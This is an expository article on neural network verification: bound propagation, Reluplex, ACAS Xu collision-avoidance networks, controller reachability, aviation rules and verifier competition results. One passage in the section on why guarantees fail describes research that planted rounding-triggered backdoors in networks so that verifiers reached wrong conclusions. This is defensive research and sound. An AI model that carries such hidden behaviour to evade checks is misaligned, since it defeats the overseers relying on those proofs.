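# Why provable guarantees in machine learning rarely reach deployed models

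## What it means to prove something about a trained model

A provable guarantee in machine learning is a mathematical proof that a trained model, or the process that trained it, has a stated property. Most of the work concerns neural networks. A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) into another (such as a score for each label the photograph might carry). Its behaviour depends on weights, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. The idea of proving things about such a function comes from formal verification in software engineering, which means proving that a program meets a written requirement. It caught on in machine learning because networks that do well on ordinary test data can fail when an input is changed so slightly that a person cannot tell it from the original. Researchers call these changed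 inputs adversarial examples, and they call a program that searches for them an attack.

### Testing and proving

Testing a model checks its output only on the inputs tested, so it can miss errors on others. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example using a network that reads handwritten digits. The input was an image of an eight, and each pixel could change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeatedly adjusts the image to make the network less likely to answer correctly. With 200 steps and ten random restarts, it found no image that the network misread. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limits that the network read as a two.

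An exhaustive proof has to cover whole sets of images at a time, because there are too many to try one by one. The digit has 784 pixels. With 256 grey levels, even a pixel that starts out black can take 26 values within the limit, so the region holds more than 10^1,100 images.

The statement to prove is called the specification. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. The network satisfies the specification if every input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. *FAME* (2026) has a typical example, which starts with an image of a seven and a radius ε. The specification holds if, for every image within ε of the original, the network scores "seven" higher than every other digit.

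The perturbation region is the set of inputs within distance ε of a given input, so its shape depends on how distance is measured. The two most common measures are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel, so every pixel can change by up to ε at once, and in two dimensions the region is a square. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, which makes the region a disc in two dimensions. Radii in the two measures are not directly comparable. If all 784 pixels in an image of a digit change by 0.1, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1 and the ℓ2 distance is 2.8.

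A verifier is a program that tries to prove specifications. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches a yes or no answer, given enough time. Soundness and completeness are not very useful alone. A verifier that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that an attack that reports "safe" whenever it finds nothing will never reject a safe network. It always gives an answer, but a "safe" answer proves nothing. Most verifiers that run on sizable networks are sound but incomplete. They can produce proofs, but when they fail, nobody knows whether the property holds, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021).

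These definitions lead to two scores for a classifier. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under the attacks somebody tried. Certified accuracy is the share that the model gets right and for which a verifier has proved that the label stays the same over the whole perturbation region. One of the networks that Gowal and colleagues trained classified 98.94% of 10,000 unperturbed test digits correctly. With ε = 0.1 under ℓ∞, its accuracy was 97.89% against PGD, and an exact solver with ten minutes per image certified 97.77%. The true robust accuracy lies between those last two figures, because an attack may miss errors that exist and a sound verifier may fail to prove that a stable label is stable. The gap here is twelve images, which is unusually small.

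Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier. When a less computationally demanding method replaced the exact solver, the same network's certified accuracy was 97.08%.

### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Proving that a label is stable is a minimisation problem. The margin is the correct label's score minus a rival's. If the lowest margin in the region is above zero for every rival, the label cannot change. An attack finds one point in the region, so the margin there is at or above the minimum. A sound verifier computes a number guaranteed to be at or below the minimum.

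Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete for the common kind of network described below (Li, Xie and Li's 2020 survey, *SoK*), and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Most verifiers therefore use a relaxation, a simpler over-estimate of the set of outputs the network can produce. If the over-estimate contains no bad output, the property holds.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest relaxation. It carries a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every neuron, layer by layer:

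1. At the input, a pixel with value x gets the limits x − ε and x + ε.
2. Each layer forms weighted sums of the values before it. To get the highest possible sum, take the upper limit wherever the weight is positive and the lower limit wherever it is negative, then add the layer's constant b. For the lowest possible sum, do the reverse. If W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, the new limits are u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b and l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b.
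3. Most of these networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number alone. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the method simply applies it to both limits.
4. At the last layer, the proof succeeds if the lower limit for the correct label exceeds the upper limit for every rival.

The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it leaves a gap between the proved bound and the true worst case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows where this gap comes from with a four-variable example. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and let the first layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both lie in [−2, 2], and those intervals are exact. If the next layer adds them, interval arithmetic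 gives [−4, 4], but y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. For the sum to reach 4, y₁ would need x₂ = 1 while y₂ needed x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic allows this because it tracks the range of each neuron but not the fact that both depend on the same inputs.

Linear bounds keep that dependence. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, replaces each neuron with its expression in terms of the previous layer, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. In the example, y₁ + y₂ becomes 2x₁ + 0x₂. Under ℓ∞, the extreme values of such an expression are its value at the centre of the region plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Here that gives 0 ± 1 × (2 + 0), which is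 exact.

The substitution works because everything so far is linear, and a ReLU is not. If a neuron's input is certain to stay on one side of zero throughout the region, the ReLU acts as a straight line there (either zero or the identity) and costs nothing. Trouble comes from unstable neurons, whose input c ranges over an interval [l, u] with l below zero and u above it. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, enclosed the output d of such a neuron with three inequalities:

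- d ≥ 0
- d ≥ c
- d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l)

With c on the horizontal axis and d on the vertical axis, the constraints form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU runs along the two lower sides, and the rest of the triangle consists of points the ReLU cannot produce. No smaller convex shape contains the ReLU over that interval. CROWN simplifies further by using only one straight line above the neuron and one below, so that backward substitution can pass through it.

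A small extension of the example shows how much precision this loses. If we apply a ReLU to y₁ and y₂ before adding them, the true sum ranges from 0 to 2, but intervals give an upper limit of 4. The upper side of each triangle is (y + 2)/2, so the triangles limit the sum to (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2, which equals x₁ + 2 and is at most 3. This is tighter than 4 but still 50% above the true maximum. No other use of the same triangles can lower the limit, because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where y₁ and y₂ both equal 1, they allow each ReLU to output 1.5 instead of 1, for a total of 3.

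Suppose the specification requires that the sum never exceed 2.5. This holds, so no attack can find a counterexample, but both methods return "unknown". A complete verifier can prove it by branch and bound, which splits the region according to whether each unstable neuron's input is positive or negative. The network is linear on each piece, so the verifier can compute the sum's exact maximum, which is 2. However, n unstable neurons can produce 2ⁿ pieces.

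Linear bounds take little computation by comparison. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. But solving for the best answer that the triangles permit takes several hours to several days for one image on a typical CIFAR-10 network, according to Li and colleagues. The choice of method matters more in deeper networks, because each layer's over-estimate feeds into the next. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced linear bounds with intervals at some of the intermediate neurons in digit-reading networks with 256 neurons per layer. The final bounds changed by up to 5.6 in the 256×4 network and by up to 792 in the 256×6 network.

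### How large is large?

Most published results use three image datasets of increasing input size. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 784 input values per image (28 by 28 pixels). CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072. ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, has about 150,000 at the usual resolution.

Current language models are well beyond the top of that range. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, published with the model's weights in November 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about 20,000 times as many as VGG-16, a well-known ImageNet classifier with 138 million. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese technology site ITHome, that the model uses about 104 billion of those parameters at a time and accepts about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input.

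Parameter count alone is not enough to measure progress in verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the annual competition for verifiers, lists both the number of parameters and the effective input dimension for each benchmark. The effective input dimension is the number of input values that the specification allows to vary.

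| Network | Parameters | Effective input dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice network | up to 67 million | 2 |
| Image generator joined to a checking network | up to 68 million | 5 |
| Small CIFAR-10 vision transformers | up to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | from a single pixel to 150,528 values |

The lattice network has almost nine hundred times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but it has only two inputs. A verifier can therefore divide the input region into a grid of 10,000 small squares and bound the network on each, where even crude bounds are tight. With 3,072 inputs, halving every side of the region produces 2^3072 pieces, a number with 925 digits. VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, appears at both ends of its range in the table with the same weights, because one proof covers changes to a single pixel and the other covers changes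 to all of them.

The two numbers don't account for how the network was trained. Li and colleagues estimate that complete verifiers can handle around 100,000 neurons within several minutes if the network was trained with verification in mind, and around 10,000 if it wasn't.

Certified training means training a network so that its robustness is easier to prove afterwards. "Verified training" can refer to this, but it can also refer to proof of training, which is cryptographic evidence that a model came from a stated procedure and dataset. Proof of training doesn't establish how the finished network behaves, so a network with a valid proof can still be easy to attack.

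### Three explanations and how to test them

Three common explanations for why guarantees so rarely cover the models people use are that there is too little compute, that the bounds are too loose, and that the property being proved is the wrong one. Each has a different remedy (more hardware, better relaxations, or rethinking what to prove), so it matters which explanation is right for a given line of work.

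If compute is the limit, running the same method on more hardware should decide more cases. Memory is certainly short. Standard bound-propagation software needs a layer's weights, and the matrices of its linear bounds, to fit on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread one very wide layer over two 48-gigabyte processors and cut the peak memory on each from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 问舟 puts at 5.6 terabytes in 16-bit precision, would fill more than a hundred such processors before any proof began. But fitting a network into memory does not decide a case, so the test should count decided cases and measure how many more each doubling of hardware adds. If splitting one more neuron doubles the work, doubling the hardware allows only one more split, and no realistic budget will be enough to decide the remaining cases.

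If proofs are limited by loose bounds, they should fail on inputs where attacks also fail. If the network is simply fragile, attacks succeed and there is no robustness to prove. This test can mislead, because an attack may fail only because it is a poor one, as with the eight that turned out to be a two. On small networks, an exact solver can determine whether a successful attack exists.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, ran a version of this test that also bears on compute. They used more than 22 processor-years to find the best bounds that any relaxation treating one layer at a time could give on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The resulting radii were only slightly larger than those from an existing fast method. The smallest perturbations that PGD needed to change a label were consistently 1.5 to 5 times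 larger than these improved radii, so for that family of methods the extra computation closed little of the gap. Complete verifiers fall outside the family because they split cases and can use more computation to get tighter bounds, which is why the compute test has to hold the method fixed.

If the limit is in formulating the right property, faster hardware and perfect bounds would not help. Even an exact proof that took no computation might not meet the needs of whoever deploys the system, because the proved property is a stand-in for the wanted one, and sometimes nobody can write the wanted one down. Ehlers observed that formalising what separates a 2 from a 7 across all common handwriting styles is so hard that people leave the task to learning. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, makes the same point about dogs and cats, noting that anyone who could state precisely which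 pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. Researchers mostly prove stability around known examples because they can state that property, but it does not cover a photograph that resembles none of the examples.

A proof may also fail to apply to the deployed network, because verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic. The deployed network rounds at every step, so its result depends on the order of operations. In double precision, rounding downwards and working from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by such differences, and every verifier they tested reached wrong conclusions about them. An attacker has to plant this kind of backdoor, so the result isn't evidence that rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. But a specification for a deployed system would have to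 cover the machine that runs the network as well as the weights.

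## Verifying small collision-avoidance and control networks

A specification is much easier to write when a network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds instead of pixels. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and gives one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

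### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a table that gave a score for every advisory at every point on a grid of possible encounters. The table took hundreds of gigabytes to store. Removing grid points cut this by a factor of 180, but the remaining 600 million numbers still needed more than two gigabytes. Modern computers can easily hold that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) therefore looked for a version small enough to run on older equipment, which meant less than about 120 megabytes.

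Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes differed from the table on the best advisory at more than 6% of grid points. A single neural network with about 600,000 parameters differed at only 2% and took up 2.4 megabytes, but it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. The researchers then split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). In ten million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.451 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.472 for the table, but they reversed the direction of their advisories slightly more often.

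Simulations cannot rule out a bad advisory between the simulated points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tried to rule out such advisories with a complete verifier of the same name. Each of the paper's 45 networks has five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, or about 13,300 parameters. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

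### Ten properties and their cost

Property 3, for example, specifies that "clear of conflict" must not be the best-scoring advisory when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly at the aircraft, with both moving at 960 feet per second or more. An engineer can write this specification because every input is a physical quantity and nobody disputes that "clear of conflict" would be wrong.

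| Property | Networks | Result | Hours for decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays within a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
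| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 |
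| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex proved the property in 130 of the 171 questions, refuted it in 36 and left five undecided. Because it is complete, a finished run ends in either a proof or a concrete counterexample, so only those five cases remain in the usual gap between proofs and attacks. However, the program used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues state that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

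Even here, the specifications were not always right. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Checking property 8 exposed a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the researchers planned to fix it by retraining.

The properties also cover very different amounts of the input space. Property 7, which timed out, covers every distance, angle and speed the network accepts. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of that space by volume. Volume is a poor measure of a property's value, since property 3 concerns some of the most dangerous encounters, but a list of such properties leaves most of the input space without any guarantee.

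Verification time rises steeply with the size of the region. Katz and colleagues also checked whether the advisory stays the same within a given ℓ∞ distance of five arbitrary inputs. For one of these inputs, the check took six seconds at a radius of 0.01 and four hours at a radius of 0.1.

### How Reluplex extends the simplex method

Reluplex proves a property by searching for an input that violates it and establishing that none exists. The search builds on the simplex method, a standard procedure for deciding whether linear equations and inequalities have a solution. Simplex gives the variables values that satisfy the equations but may lie outside their permitted ranges. It then repairs one out-of-range variable at a time, rearranging the equations so that other variables change to compensate. If a variable is out of range and no permitted change to the others can bring it back, there is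 no solution.

A ReLU does not fit this scheme because it is not linear. Reluplex represents each ReLU neuron by two variables, its input and its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input. It corrects these mismatches the same way it corrects out-of-range values.

An example network has one input, x, and two hidden ReLU neurons, which receive x and −x. Its output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs. Can an input between 0 and 1 produce an output between 0.5 and 1?

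1. Every variable starts at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two neurons, so Reluplex raises the first neuron's outgoing value to 0.5 as well.
3. That neuron now has 0 going in and 0.5 coming out, which no ReLU allows. Reluplex raises the incoming value to 0.5.
4. The incoming value equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. Every condition holds, and x = 0.5 is the answer.

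The search never had to split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases. Reluplex does this only when repairs keep failing, which in these experiments meant after five repairs to the same neuron. Each split also tightens the limits on other neurons, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs determined the state of all the rest. They also gave Gurobi, a commercial solver, eight simpler verification problems on two of the networks. It solved three quickly and timed out on the five that needed splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

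### Why the problem is NP-complete

The general problem is to decide whether some input satisfies one set of linear conditions while the network's output satisfies another. Katz and colleagues argued that this problem is NP-complete, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

The hardness proof turns 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

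- "Not c" becomes 1 − c.
- The clause "A or B or not C" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). This equals 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is.
- The network adds up the clauses. With m clauses, the total is m exactly when all of them are true.
- Inputs can be any real number, so something must force them to be 0 or 1. The expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ is zero only at those two values, and the output condition requires it to be zero for every input.

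The last step is one of the repairs. The original was meant to allow only inputs within a small distance ε of 0 or 1, but it also allowed an input of 2ε. With the repairs, a fast method for answering every network question would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The other half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP, meaning that a short hint is enough to check a "yes" answer quickly. The hint lists which ReLUs are active. Fixing these leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the hint, without showing that it could be written in a reasonable number of digits.

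Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can answer all such questions in time polynomial in the size of the network. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and separately for networks whose weights and biases are restricted to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

None of this determines how long a particular trained network will take to verify. An ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, yet property 1 needed an average of about 37,000 splits per network. The hard networks in the proof also have an input for every logical variable, whereas ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges into pieces. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a tutorial for the 2026 release of MATLAB, uses this method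 to prove property 6, which took 50 hours in 2017. Its verifier combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

A correct advisory at one moment does not guarantee that two aircraft miss each other, because the outcome also depends on how the aircraft respond and what the network outputs next. Reachability analysis accounts for this by tracking sets of states over time. It takes the set of all permitted starting states, bounds the controller's output over that set, and uses the equations of motion to enclose every state the system could be in after one control period. This enclosure becomes the starting set for the next period. If no enclosure touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for the time analysed. However, each enclosure is slightly too large, and the excess carries over into the next.

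*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual friendly competition for this kind of analysis. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed, and the car in front suddenly slows down. All four tools proved that the cars stay a safe distance apart for the next five seconds, each in 3.2 seconds or less.

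The quadrotor benchmark shows how much verification results depend on the method. Its controller has 12 inputs and about 9,300 parameters, and must bring the aircraft to a set height and keep it there within a five-second window. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting region into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting region a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions. It failed on the full region because its bounds were too loose, since CORA's proof shows that the controller works there.

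The benchmarks also include VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that gives climb and descent advisories using nine networks of about 1,900 parameters each. An aircraft descends towards an intruder about 130 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten one-second steps. The pilot may respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations, and the full specification covers every choice. The tools checked a simpler version in which the pilot always picks the middle option or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer.

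At an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, the property held in both cases. At 22.5 it held only for the middle option, and at 25.5 and 28.5 it failed in both cases. No run took more than 0.4 seconds. A failure does not mean a collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the ten steps end.

The result can also depend on how a tool models the control loop. Most of the tools assume that the controller updates its output at fixed intervals, while immrax assumes that it reacts continuously. On a benchmark with a single pendulum, immrax found a violation, while the other three tools proved that the property held. These results don't contradict each other because they concern different systems, but only one of those systems can match a given piece of hardware.

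The controllers in the competition have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Two of the benchmarks remain unsolved. On one, balancing a pole on a cart, CORA succeeded only when the starting region was shrunk to 40% of its width in each dimension. On the other, a spacecraft docking task, simulations look stable, but the computed enclosures of the reachable states grow until they are useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety condition, a speed limit that rises with distance. The condition is non-linear in the spacecraft's position and velocity coordinates because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the set of solved cases hardly changed, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

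Proving Lyapunov stability avoids the build-up of error over time. The proof uses a function V that assigns a number to every state, is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. The energy of a pendulum slowed by friction behaves roughly like this. If V falls throughout a region that the system cannot leave, the system must settle at the target, however long that takes. The verifier only has to check one step from every state in the region. The main difficulty is then finding V, which may itself be a neural network.

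The Lyapunov benchmark in the 2025 verification competition has six inputs and 275 parameters, about a fiftieth as many parameters as one ACAS Xu network. The developers of α,β-CROWN told Kaulen and colleagues that, for problems of this type, a new way of discarding already-settled parts of the search can cut running time by more than half.

### What aviation authorities ask for

The verified ACAS Xu networks are not known to be in use on any aircraft. Katz and colleagues called them an early prototype and wrote that development of the system had so far focused on the lookup table. NASA's Ikhana aircraft carried ACAS Xu in a 2014 flight test, but this does not show that the networks were on board. In 2018, Julian and colleagues wrote that using neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics was unprecedented, and suggested that Reluplex might eventually provide a route to certification.

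European rules for such systems are still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. The Czech civil aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the proposal to 10 November 2025. The proposal's full title includes "acceptable means of compliance", EASA's term for ways an applicant can show that a product meets the rules.

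According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA's proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards such requirements as developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne.

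The agency's framework sets objectives for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that a training process can be trusted, but lets the applicant choose the tools and methods. A formal proof could therefore support an application, but the framework doesn't require one or guarantee that one would be sufficient. The framework also covers human factors and ethics, which a proof about a network's outputs would not address.

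Manufacturers have shown interest in verification. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, supplied benchmark networks for the 2025 competition that estimate the remaining useful life of a component. Specifications for these networks are also fairly easy to write. A small error in a sensor reading should not change the estimate much, and signs of greater wear should not lengthen it. However, none of these documents shows a verified network in service.

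## Verification tools for image classifiers and their annual competition

A verifier can often check a controller with five or six inputs by cutting the input ranges into small pieces. This method fails for image classifiers, because a specification for even a small colour photograph can let 3,072 values vary at once. The most successful tool for such networks, α,β-CROWN, divides the problem by the states of neurons instead. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, it won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, every year from 2021 to 2024. It won again in 2025 and 2026.

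### How α,β-CROWN decides a case

The tool starts from CROWN's backward linear bounds, which replace each unstable ReLU with one straight line above it and one below. The best upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, but the lower line can vary. A ReLU's output is at least zero and at least its input c, so it is at least αc for any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN picks this slope by a simple rule, while α-CROWN tunes it for each neuron by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the slopes to raise the proved lower limit. Every setting along the way gives a sound bound, so the tuning can stop at any time.

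A small example shows what tuning can gain. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let the margin be ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁. Its true minimum is 0. Suppose the specification requires the margin to stay above −0.5.

- With both slopes at 0, the lower bound is −x₁, which can be as low as −1.
- With both slopes at 1, the lower bound is x₁, which can also be as low as −1.
- With both slopes at ½, the terms cancel and the lower bound is exactly 0, which proves the specification.

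Tuning does not help with the earlier example, in which the sum of these two ReLUs must never exceed 2.5. That proof depends on the upper lines, which give a limit of 3. α,β-CROWN then turns to branch and bound:

1. It splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If this is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0, and the upper line for the second gives a limit of 2. That piece is finished.
2. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the first ReLU outputs exactly x₁ + x₂, but the limit for the sum is still 3. The tool splits this piece again, on the sign of x₁ − x₂.
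3. If both are positive, the sum is 2x₁. If only x₁ + x₂ is positive, the sum is x₁ + x₂. Neither can exceed 2, so the property holds.

The search needed three of four possible pieces. In a network with thousands of unstable neurons, the order of the splits can determine whether the search ends in a proof or a timeout.

Each split also adds a constraint that an ordinary linear bound ignores. In the piece where both ReLUs are active, the margin from the first example equals x₁. Over the whole input region x₁ can be −1, but in this piece it cannot be negative, because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both at least zero. A linear program would account for these constraints, but solving one for every piece is slow.

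β-CROWN uses dual variables instead, which are adjustable multipliers that cannot be negative. Here it subtracts β₁(x₁ + x₂) + β₂(x₁ − x₂) from the margin. Both brackets are at least zero in this piece, so the subtraction can only lower the value, and any lower limit on the result is also a lower limit on the margin. With both multipliers at ½, the expression becomes x₁ − x₁, and the limit rises from −1 to 0. Gradient ascent tunes the multipliers together with the slopes. The work consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of pieces at once.

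### The convex relaxation barrier

A method that encloses each neuron separately cannot produce a tighter bound than the best one obtainable from the triangles, however long it tunes its slopes. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and their experiments showed that the best bound improves only slightly on the one from a fast method.

Splitting gets past the barrier because a neuron whose sign is known no longer needs a triangle. Cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that link several neurons, can also get past it. In the example, requiring the two outputs to sum to at most 2 would remove the impossible points that the triangles allow, without any split. But it is hard to find useful inequalities that are easier to prove than the property itself, and in this example the inequality is the same as the property.

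BICCOS, a component of α,β-CROWN, derives cuts from the search. Suppose the tool has shown that no violation occurs when neurons A and B are both active. Let a and b equal 1 when the corresponding neuron is active and 0 when it is not. Any violation must then satisfy a + b ≤ 1, so the tool can add this inequality everywhere else in the search. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that such cuts tighten the bounds at the start of the search and reduce how deep it has to go.

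*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that gives an idea of how much all this adds. SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. On the ACAS Xu networks it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, but this probably mattered little because the networks are so small.

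### What the 2025 competition measured

A competition case consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for "unknown". The organisers run every tool on cloud machines that cost the same to rent. α,β-CROWN used one with a single GPU and 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. The time limits within a benchmark can total at most six hours.

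The 2025 competition ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks. Sixteen were in the regular track, where each benchmark needed votes from at least half the participants, and the other nine were in an extended track. The networks ranged in size from 100 parameters to 138 million (VGG-16).

α,β-CROWN decided 2,575 of the 2,699 cases in the regular track, or 95%. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because 1,080 of the cases concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 varying inputs. All 124 undecided cases came from image classifiers: 71 from CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), 27 from a mixed set of digits and small photographs, 25 from TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes) and one from a set of indoor scenes.

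| Benchmark | Parameters | Effective input dimension | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Image generator with checker | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
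| Digits and small photographs | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |

α,β-CROWN decided every case on the two-input lattice networks. The CIFAR-100 networks are less than a tenth of the size of the largest of these, yet over a third of their cases remained open. Effective input dimension does not explain everything either. TinyImageNet has three times as many varying inputs as CIFAR-100, on a network of about the same size, yet the tool decided more of its cases.

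The VGG-16 benchmark has only 18 cases, with an average of up to 20 minutes allowed for each, and some of them change a single pixel. The tool nnenum decided 15 of them without a GPU. This shows that a verifier can propagate bounds through a network of this size, but not that VGG-16's classifications stay the same when every pixel in an ordinary photograph changes by a noticeable amount.

The percentages for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks are lower than they would be for ordinary test images. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks and filtered out images for which plain CROWN could already prove the property. The 129 decided CIFAR-100 cases are therefore 64.5% of a deliberately hard selection. The team also kept only two of the four networks in the 2022 version of the benchmark, to make it less complex.

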